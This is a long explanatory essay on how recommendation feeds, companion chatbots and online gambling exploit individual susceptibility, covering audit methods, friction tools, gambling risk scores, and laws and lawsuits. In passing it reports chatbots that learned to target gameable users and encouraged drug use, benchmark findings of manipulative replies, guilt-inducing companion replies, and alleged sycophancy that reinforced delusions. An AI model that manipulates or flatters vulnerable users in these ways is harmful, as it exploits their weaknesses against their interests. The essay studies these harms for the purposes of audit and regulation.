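To look for targeting without waiting for harm, testers can send a model the same request from two users who differ in one respect. Williams and colleagues used such a pair in their restaurant owner example, and Jiang and colleagues did the same with customers who did or didn't have money problems. Because everything else is identical, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the detail that changed.

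A good assistant should speak more gently to an anxious person, so a difference between replies isn't necessarily an exploit, and testers have to judge whether each reply serves the user. They also have to guess which details about the user matter. Few testers would have thought to vary a user's favourite colour, yet that detail alone was enough for Williams's chatbot. Testing 1,000 such details at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about 50 false alarms, so any difference would need a second test on fresh conversations.

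Benchmarks usually put the same set of prompts to many models. DarkBench, published by Esben Kran and colleagues in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, such as fostering a false sense of friendship to keep people talking. They found manipulation in 48 percent of cases across 14 models. INTIMA, published the same year by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues, uses 368 messages like those people send to AI companions. It sorts replies by whether they encourage companionship or maintain a boundary. The models tested encouraged companionship much more often.

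Both benchmarks measure how a model behaves in general, so a chatbot that was clingy only with lonely users could score well on them unless the prompts made the user's loneliness clear. Running the same prompts with matched lonely and sociable profiles would reveal this behaviour. But a short profile can't reproduce what a chatbot learns about someone over months, or a conversation as long as Allan Brooks's.

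## Limits, friction and early detection of users at risk

Most users can't change what a feed or chatbot is trained to do, but they can make it slower to open, duller to look at or unavailable after midnight. Companies can add similar obstacles and watch for customers who seem to be losing control. These safeguards don't change the system's objective, so any way it has learned to exploit users still works on those who get past the obstacles.

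### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec interrupts each attempt to open a chosen app, such as Instagram, with a short wait, a message and a button to cancel. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that actual openings fell by 57 percent in a six-week field test with 280 users. People abandoned 36 percent of their attempts when the pause appeared, and by the end they were making 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these reductions mean that for every 100 attempts in the first week, users made 63 by the end and went through with about 40.

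A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the parts of the pause one at a time. The button to back out had the strongest effect and the wait also helped, but the message asking people to reconsider had no effect. But the field test had no comparison group. People probably install such an app when their use is unusually high, so some of the fall in use might have happened anyway.

Evidence from longer use is less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.3 million attempts to open apps by 1,039 one sec users, who had used one sec for 13.4 weeks on average. Over time, users made fewer attempts, but they also gave up on a smaller share of them. Some users explained that they now opened apps only when they had a reason to, while another wrote that the wait had become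 just another step in opening Instagram. It isn't possible to tell from the logs which explanation is more common.

About 27 percent of these users stopped using one sec for more than two days at least once, and their attempts to open apps rose in the hours before they stopped. This is consistent with people switching the tool off when the urge is strongest. The researchers recruited through a banner inside one sec, so people who had already deleted it could not take part.

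### Grey screens, reminders and daily limits

Turning a phone's screen grey removes some of its visual appeal without blocking anything. *A cross-over feasibility trial of smartphone grayscale mode in medical students* (Hagerty, Saretha and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 61 students, of whom 51 finished. Each spent one week with a grey screen and one with colour. Screen time averaged 319 minutes a day in grey and 347 in colour, a difference of 8 percent. Sleep and productivity did not clearly change, and one student reported watching the same shows on a laptop instead. The students recorded their own screen time and entered zero for days without data, which could have distorted the averages.

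Reminders based on a person's own limits have saved a similar amount of time. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to get the reminder app Wellspent or nothing. The reminders started in the second week of the three-week trial and were optional in the third. Wellspent users spent 29 minutes a day less on their most problematic app and were less inclined to call their phone use problematic. But their scores on a six-question scale of problematic social media use, the trial's main outcome, did not improve significantly.

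Such trials are mostly short, and many are methodologically weak. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Apps Designed to Reduce Mobile Phone Use* found 19 studies of 13 apps and rated one as strong and 11 as weak. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which used only features built into iPhones, the old pattern of use began to return after a few days.

A default limit reaches people who would never install a tool to restrict their use. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors in March 2023, but teenagers can easily get past it. According to Kentucky's lawsuit, described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an internal experiment found that the limit's prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if use fell by more than 10 percent.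 TikTok replied that the complaint contains selective quotations and outdated documents taken out of context.

A similar pop-up seemed to work much better in *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026). After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, participants got a pop-up, black spots that slowly covered the screen, or vibrations that grew stronger. Half of them stopped within 7 seconds of the pop-up, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 for the spots. But the researchers paid participants for each completed questionnaire, which appeared only after they stopped scrolling. The study also had no condition without an interruption, so it compares the three designs but doesn't show how much any of them reduced scrolling.

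OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 but gave no figures in its announcement on whether people took the breaks. The TikTok experiment suggests that an easily dismissed prompt may do little on its own. In a companion app, the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded could also weaken a reminder's effect.

Instructions to use social media less have the same weakness as reminders. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four experiments in which researchers told young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Across more than 870 participants, most of those given a limit exceeded it, and their mental health did not improve. This is evidence against giving the instruction, but it can't show what would happen to people who kept to the limit.

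A stricter measure did improve mental health, along with attention and well-being. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) had volunteers use an app that blocked their phone's internet connection for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. But keeping the block on was hard, and only about a quarter of the 467 participants had it active for at least ten of the fourteen days.

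Limits at a fixed time of day may be easier to tolerate. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, commissioned a month-long pilot in which 309 families tried one of three restrictions on teenagers' social media: 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or removal of the apps. eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that families found the curfew easiest to keep and that it brought the most consistent improvements in sleep. The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance because it cut off conversations with friends. The evidence comes from interviews with families who knew what the pilot was testing, so it is better evidence of which rules people can tolerate than of how those rules affect health.

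People can also try to change the feed itself. In 2022 Mozilla analysed data from more than 22,000 volunteers and found that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11 percent. SwitchTube, a research prototype described in *Before You Scroll Again*, lets people hide YouTube's recommendations when they have come for a particular video and bring them back when they want to browse. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a test in which disabling infinite scrolling and similar features reduced distraction by 21 percent.

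### Who gets the benefit

A tool can help its users without reaching the people who need it. In the "Digital Addiction" experiment, people with more signs of addiction gained the most from setting limits, but few people had used a limiting app beforehand. Similarly, an earlier paper from the Wellspent trial project found no overall effect on stress, but found a reduction among people whose phone use had been most problematic at the start.

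Susceptible people may also need more forceful interruptions. In Meinhardt and colleagues' study, participants with low self-control stopped sooner for the pop-up than for the vibrations, while those with high self-control responded about equally to both. Replacing pop-ups with gentler friction could make a tool more pleasant for most people but less useful for those who struggle to stop. The finding comes from the people who persisted with the study. Of the 792 who registered, 524 never installed the app, and the main analysis covered only the 104 who had seen all three designs within the week.

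The hardest part of using a digital self-control tool may be keeping it switched on. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues) studied 252 people who had disabled the reminders in an app called Detox. The researchers prompted 138 of them to set up the reminders again, and 46 percent agreed. Those who agreed had already been using stricter settings than those who refused, so the prompt mostly brought back people who were still trying. Those who refused then became less engaged at about the same rate as people who had received no prompt.

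These tools do not seem to work less well on susceptible people. The larger problem is that such people may not install them, or may turn them off when the urge comes. A default limit gets around the need to install anything, but only helps if it is harder to dismiss than TikTok's. Strong lockouts work better than notifications, according to *Before You Scroll Again*, but they also frustrate users into abandoning them.

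One way to reduce the frustration is to interrupt people only when they go on longer than they meant to. A planned three-hour film would then not trigger an interruption. In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) asked 37 Android users about their intentions over at least two weeks, compared the answers with what the users did, and explored whether a model could predict the gap in real time. In *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious system, in which phones and wearable devices would continuously monitor signs of risk and an AI system would choose when to help. The gambling industry has much more experience with such monitoring.

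### From deposits to a risk score

An online gambling company records and timestamps every deposit, bet and withdrawal. A player-tracking model turns these records into features that might indicate trouble, such as several deposits in one session, chasing losses (betting more to win back lost money) and playing through the night. It then uses data from past customers whose outcomes are known to learn how much weight to give each feature.

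A simple version adds the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With invented weights, the score might be

s = −5 + 0.5 × deposits per day of play + 3 × share of losing sessions followed by a new deposit within an hour + 2 × share of bets between midnight and 5 a.m.

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

| Customer | Deposits per day | Losing sessions followed by a deposit | Night bets | s | Risk |
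|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional player | 1 | 10% | 5% | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| Player who chases losses | 4 | 60% | 50% | −0.2 | 45% |
| Nurse on night shifts | 1 | 10% | 100% | −2.2 | 10% |

The nurse differs from the occasional player only in betting after midnight, yet her estimated risk is six times as high. Real models use many more features and can learn that night play matters less when there are no other warning signs, but they can still flag people who have unusual routines and no gambling problem.

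Signs of problem gambling can appear early in betting records. Julia Braverman and Howard Shaffer examined customers' first month on a betting site and found a small group who bet often and intensively, varied their stakes widely and raised them over the month. Of this group, 73 percent later closed their accounts because of gambling problems. In a later study of 1,287 online casino players, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths found that those who reported gambling problems lost more money and made more deposits per session, and emptied their accounts more often.

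W. Spencer Murch and colleagues (2023) matched the records of about 9,000 customers of Loto-Québec's gambling site with their answers to a questionnaire on gambling problems. Given one customer with problems and one without, their best model ranked the one with problems as riskier about 84 percent of the time (an area under the curve of about 0.84), compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A model for detecting at-risk users is limited by the outcome it is trained to predict. Many models predict self-exclusion, in which customers ask a company to bar them, because companies have records of it. But some people bar themselves in annoyance after one bad night, and many with serious problems never do. A model trained on self-exclusion may miss those who don't recognise that they have a problem. Questionnaires avoid this, but only for people who answer them honestly.

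### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good model makes many mistakes when few users are at risk. If 2 percent of 10,000 users are at risk, a test that catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the others will correctly flag 160 users and wrongly flag 980.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

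Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, or about 14 percent, but a flagged user is still seven times as likely to be at risk as the average user. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how flagged users are treated. Few people would mind an unnecessary message about their spending, but closing 980 accounts by mistake would be hard to defend.

If a second check has the same accuracy as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it confirms 128 of the 160 true cases and only 98 of the 980 false ones, so 57 percent of the remaining flags are right. However, the two checks together miss 72 of the 200 people at risk, up from 40 with the first check alone. Another model using the same deposits and times would make related mistakes and would probably flag the nurse again, but a phone call could clear her in a minute.

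### Calls, caps and self-exclusion

Phone calls have some of the best evidence among gambling safeguards. Jakob Jonsson and colleagues formed 1,003 matched groups of three from the top 0.5 percent of customers by annual spending at Norway's state gambling company. In each group, one person got a call about their losses, one got a letter and one got neither. Over 12 weeks, expected losses (the amount bet multiplied by the house's average cut) fell by 29 percent after a call, 15 percent after a letter and 3 percent with no contact. After a year, the falls were 30, 13 and 7 percent. The researchers chose people by spending, not by a risk score, so the trial doesn't show how well calls would work for everyone a risk model flags.

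Voluntary limits have been less effective. In a 2019 trial with 4,328 Finnish online gamblers, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues prompted some to set a deposit limit. The prompted gamblers were more likely to set one, but they lost as much as the others over the next 90 days. Gamblers can respond to a prompt by setting a limit too high to reduce their spending.

Gamblers can't opt out of mandatory limits. Since 2016, Norway's state gambling company has capped customers' losses at 20,000 kroner a month across its games, and customers must set a personal limit below the cap. In national surveys, the share of Norwegians with a gambling problem fell from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 0.6 percent in 2022. The cap alone can't explain this fall, which began years after the cap was introduced. Norway also tightened other rules and acted against foreign gambling sites during this period.

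A flat cap on losses mainly restrains people with a lot of money. Norway's cap would allow losses of 240,000 kroner a year, and many households would be ruined long before they reached it. Problem gamblers are more likely than big spenders to be poor, so a cap based on income would protect more of them, but the gambling company would have to know each customer's income.

Self-exclusion is the strongest measure that gamblers can choose for themselves, and a national register blocks them from every licensed site at once. Even so, in a 2020 survey of about 1,000 Swedish online gamblers by Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff, 38 percent of the roughly 7 percent who had used the national register had gambled while excluded. This figure is rough because it represents fewer than 30 people. Self-exclusion probably works less well for feeds and chatbots, since someone who bars themselves from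 one app can usually open a free alternative within a minute.

### The same score can guide marketing

A score that identifies people who chase losses also identifies people likely to accept a free bet after a loss. Mistakes matter less to a company when it uses the score for marketing than when it uses it to restrict accounts. Closing all 1,140 flagged accounts would lose the company 980 customers who had no problem, while sending them all an offer would waste at most 980 cheap messages. A score too inaccurate to justify restrictions can therefore still be profitable for targeting offers.

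Measures of habit can also be used either to protect users or to retain them. Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok calculated a "habit moment", reached when a new user has watched 260 videos in the first week, and presented such findings internally to help increase retention. With videos as short as eight seconds, a user could reach it in under 35 minutes. The app could use the same threshold to decide when to offer a limit. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest inferring impulsivity from phone data so that impulsive people get clearer reminders, citing a study that used call logs and charging behaviour. A shop could use the same inference to decide who sees a countdown timer. A recovering gambler has already sued Sky Betting over marketing that drew on his data.

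One proposed answer is to separate the data, so that a protection team calculates the scores and the marketing department receives only a list of people it must not contact. Marketing would not see the scores, but a model trained on responses to offers could still identify the same people from their deposits, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot found gameable users through their favourite colour. An auditor could use these scores to check whether high-scoring customers receive more offers, so deleting the scores would remove a way to catch abuse.

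An independent body could hold the data instead. Britain's self-exclusion register, GAMSTOP, already works roughly this way. A non-profit organisation keeps the list, and gambling companies check customers against it. An independent holder could also see patterns that no single company can. Someone who loses £400 at each of five sites looks like a moderate customer to each one. But a central record of people with poor self-control would be valuable to thieves, lenders and employers. The holder could limit the damage by telling a company only whether it may send someone an offer, though the company would still learn something about the person from a refusal. For phone use, the device could calculate the score and never send it anywhere, but then nobody outside could check that it worked.

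A duty of care would require companies to act on signs of harm. It would be better for this duty to cover anything a company could have learned from data it already uses for marketing, because a duty that covered only what the company had worked out would reward it for not looking.

Critics object that this lets companies decide how adults spend their time and money. The objection has some force, because in the screening example six out of seven interventions would fall on people who are not at risk. Companies could start with a message or a call and impose a restriction only after a person has reviewed the case. Making protection voluntary answers more of the objection but weakens the protection. *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain plans a midnight curfew on social media for 16- and 17-year-olds from spring 2027, along with default limits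 on infinite scrolling. The curfew is voluntary, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026), so a teenager who can't stop scrolling at midnight will be able to turn it off.

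## Laws and court cases on exploiting individual susceptibility

A law can restrict the exploitation of susceptibility by banning certain effects on people or certain designs, limiting the use of personal data, or making companies pay for harm afterwards. Most of these laws protect children or groups that legislators already regard as vulnerable, and few were written for adults with unusual weaknesses.

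### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. An authority has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even without a manipulative technique, if this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under either ban, the distortion can be the aim or the effect of the system, so an authority need not prove that anyone intended it. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover,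 whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(b) covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or poverty, so it doesn't protect someone whose only vulnerability is that they can't stop watching true crime. A long-term gambling disorder might count as a disability, but most people who watch for longer than they intended have no diagnosis.

Article 5(1)(a) does not list protected groups and could cover a purely individual weakness. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on both bans in February 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines include examples of systems that Article 5(1)(a) could prohibit, such as chatbots that exploit individual vulnerabilities to lead people into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities. This fairly describes Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots, which encouraged gameable users to take drugs.

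It is harder to show that a video feed breaks the rules. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes as operating transparently, supporting free and informed consent, and complying with other laws. Another firm, Arthur Cox, gives the example of personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and user preferences. Showing true crime to a person who always watches it looks very similar. The harm may also be too small to count as significant. Arthur Cox lists severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and the affected person's vulnerability among the factors that make harm significant, and an authority would have to argue that months of lost sleep meet that standard.

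### Feeds without profiling, and the TikTok cases

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Choosing that version removes most of the match term in the earlier formula but leaves the content's average pull. Platforms can still make the personalised feed the default, and people who underestimate how long they watch have little reason to change it. The setting can also be hard to find. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier for Dutch users to reach and to stop reverting to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

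The same platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to people's physical and mental well-being. Under this duty, the Commission issued preliminary findings in February 2026 that TikTok's design breaks the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's reasoning that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings categorically false.

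On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went on to challenge TikTok's recommender itself. It objected to "rabbit holes", in which a person who watches videos about, say, weight loss or sadness gets more and more of them. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* mentions the effect on vulnerable adults as well as minors. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They also said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly.

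According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to preferences that users explicitly state, and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of annual revenue.

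Dropping viewing time would change the data used to personalise the feed. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment with ideal preferences suggests that this could help. But a "like" is also an explicit signal, and someone drawn to sad videos may like every one of them.

A case is easier to prove by this route than under the AI Act, because the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce a risk, not that a particular video made a particular user ill. But the risk must be systemic. On a platform with 45 million users, a weakness shared by one in a thousand affects 45,000 people and may attract attention if the harm is severe, but a weakness that only a handful of people have probably won't.

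### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

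Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some AI interactions. Companies would have to let users switch off features that were designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports in the critique *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects users to click through inconvenient settings, as they do with cookie banners, until everyone is tired of the law. The evidence on self-control tools supports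 this worry, since many people who would benefit from a limit never set one.

The proposal would also let continuing to use a service count as a "transactional decision", so consumer law could apply to a free app that takes up people's time.

The Digital Fairness Act treats vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new Article 5(3), quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. A recent bereavement might qualify, but a fondness for arguing with strangers almost certainly wouldn't, even if it took up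 a lot of the consumer's time.

The rules on personal data are narrow. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm a consumer whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor or vulnerable, but traders wouldn't have to process any extra data to find out, so a company could comply by not checking. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12, on advertising, doesn't contain that ban, which would have come closer than anything else in the package to prohibiting the use of a specific susceptibility.

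### A problem gambler's consent

A British case has tested whether data protection law already does some of this. RTM, the claimant, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices or browser, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. RTM argued that this was unlawful and had led him to gamble and lose more than he would have otherwise. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the data protection regulator reprimanded the company in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully.

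The company's defence depended on RTM's consent. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that he had deliberately taken steps that indicated consent, but that his consent was not valid because his gambling condition had compromised his autonomy. Under that reasoning, ticking the same box could be valid consent for one customer but not for another.

The appeal judges rejected this on 21 April 2026. According to the Court of Appeal's summary of the judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the person consented through a clear statement or action, and that the consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person's state of mind doesn't matter, even if their ability to make autonomous decisions was impaired. The court also rejected a suggestion from both the company and the regulator that consent might depend on whether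 the company knew, or should have known, that a customer was a problem gambler. It held that the trial judge had been wrong to treat the company's profiling of RTM for marketing as necessarily unlawful, and sent the case back to the High Court.

The judges reasoned that a company can't see a customer's state of mind when the customer clicks. But their ruling means that consent offers no special protection to the people whose choices are least free. The court did not decide that exploiting a problem gambler is lawful. Data protection law separately requires companies to use data fairly, and Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, warns businesses that non-binding remarks in the judgment may have given claimants a different argument.

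### American laws on feeds and chatbots

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed". The laws define such a feed, with some exceptions, as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device, regardless of whether the feed is addictive. Children can still scroll endlessly through posts from accounts they follow, so the laws limit personalisation but leave much of the content's average appeal intact. The restrictions don't apply to adults.

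New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. Until January 2027, California's law covers only users a platform knows are minors. From then on, it requires platforms to estimate users' ages.

The main objection to both is free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as constitutionally protected expression, at least when it reflects the platform's own standards. The court left open whether this covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A feed that maximises watch time without applying any standards about what is worth watching may therefore have the weakest claim to protection. Real feeds combine users' behaviour with the platform's standards, because platforms also demote content that they consider harmful or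 dull.

NetChoice, a trade association, used the same argument against California. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand and blocked only a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on its algorithm, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits that November.

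Companies that claim their feeds as their own expression risk losing the protection of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her a video of a choking "challenge", an appeals court held that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so were not protected by Section 230. The law is less useful to chatbot companies because their systems generate the text themselves, but these companies have also invoked free speech. In May 2025 a Florida judge declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to rule that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech.

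California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Known minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a company's failure to comply can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would also have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that requirement, the only one aimed at compulsive use by adults.

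### Verdicts, settlements and the suits against OpenAI

Injured users can sue under ordinary negligence law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. To get around Section 230, her lawyers challenged the design of the apps, including endless feeds and autoplay, rather than the posts. Meta blamed her difficulties on a troubled home life, but the jury had to decide only whether negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not whether it was the sole cause. Both companies disputed the verdict.

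A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety and engaging in unfair practices. The state sued under its consumer protection law, which allows a penalty for each violation and doesn't require proof of how each child was harmed. In August Meta agreed to settle with state attorneys general. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion.

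States are now using similar arguments against chatbots. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately but coordinated the cases, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged violence or self-harm.

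OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. No court has yet tested the allegations in the October suits. As summarised, the suits allege that ChatGPT was too agreeable with everybody, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. They don't depend on showing that ChatGPT identified susceptible users and treated them differently.

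### Proving that a product caused the harm

Companies and their defenders argue that nobody has shown these products cause addiction. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features in the Digital Fairness Act cause addiction, and that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder. It adds that books and television could also be addictive by the proposal's standard of "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

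ITIF is right about the diagnosis, and few trials isolate single features. But a law against compulsive use doesn't need a diagnosis of addiction. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with phone limits found evidence of unwanted use without diagnosing anyone. The comparison with books is a stronger objection to the word "excessive", which could mean merely "a lot" unless it refers to the user's own intentions.

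Proof is harder in an individual lawsuit, where a court usually asks whether the product more likely than not contributed to this person's harm. Suppose 2 percent of people develop a serious problem without an app and 3 percent with it. If the app's only effect is to add cases, it is responsible for one in three of the problems among its users. A user whose only evidence was these averages would lose, because the chance that the app contributed to their problem would be below 50 percent.

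Now suppose that one user in eight has a particular susceptibility, that the app raises these users' risk from 2 to 10 percent, and that it has no effect on the rest. The overall rate is still 3 percent. But if a susceptible user develops a problem, the chance that the app caused it is 8 in 10, while for anyone else it is zero. Claimants who can show that they are susceptible can therefore prove that the app caused their harm. The company may be able to tell from its records which users are susceptible, but a claimant has to obtain those records through the court.

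Under the "eggshell skull" rule in negligence law, a careless defendant must pay for the claimant's full injury, even if an unusual weakness made it much worse than an ordinary person's would have been. The claimant still has to show that the defendant was careless, which usually means that it should have foreseen harm of that kind. If a company's own model predicted that a certain user would keep watching until three in the morning, the company would find it difficult to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

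### China's duty to look for dependence

Since March 2022, China has prohibited recommendation algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively, and has required companies to let people turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. It has since added rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of these rules in December 2025 and issued the final version with other agencies in April 2026. They took effect in July.

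The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also required providers to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. American and European laws mostly leave users to notice such problems themselves.

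Such a duty could identify people with a rare susceptibility before they were seriously harmed, if their conversations showed signs of dependence. But like the gambling companies' risk scores, the monitoring raises many false alarms and can be used to exploit people as easily as to protect them. It also covers private conversations, under a government that closely controls online speech.

### Which rules could detect harm to a few

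| Rule | What someone must show | Adults with an unusual susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and likely significant harm | Covered, if all of this can be proved |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation | Mostly not covered |
| Digital Services Act | Failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Covered if enough people are affected |
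| New York and California feed laws | Use of a minor's data without a parent's consent | Not covered |
| Negligence suits | Carelessness that contributed to one person's harm | Covered, but only after the harm |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Failure to monitor users or intervene | Covered for human-like chatbots |

A ban on an effect fits the problem best because it applies regardless of the product's design or the user, but it is also the hardest to enforce. If a chatbot manipulates 2 users in 100, an inspector who tests it with an ordinary profile will probably see nothing wrong.

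Design rules are easy to check, since anyone can see whether an app has autoplay. They target features that hold most people's attention, so they can help susceptible people without anyone having to identify who is susceptible. But they don't cover exploitation through the content itself. A chatbot with no streaks or notifications could still learn what to say to keep a particular lonely person talking.

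Restrictions on data don't require anyone to detect the harm either, because they remove the information needed to match content to a person's susceptibilities. They also remove personalisation that people value, and they are poorly suited to chatbots, which can adapt to what a person has written in the past ten minutes without a stored profile.

People who have been harmed can sue even if there are few of them, but they can't see how the system treated other users. Regulators and researchers could compare users if they had the logs. The Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to demand data from the largest platforms and gives approved researchers a right to request it for work on systemic risks. With that data, they could check whether the users who respond most strongly to a kind of content get more of it than their stated preferences would justify.
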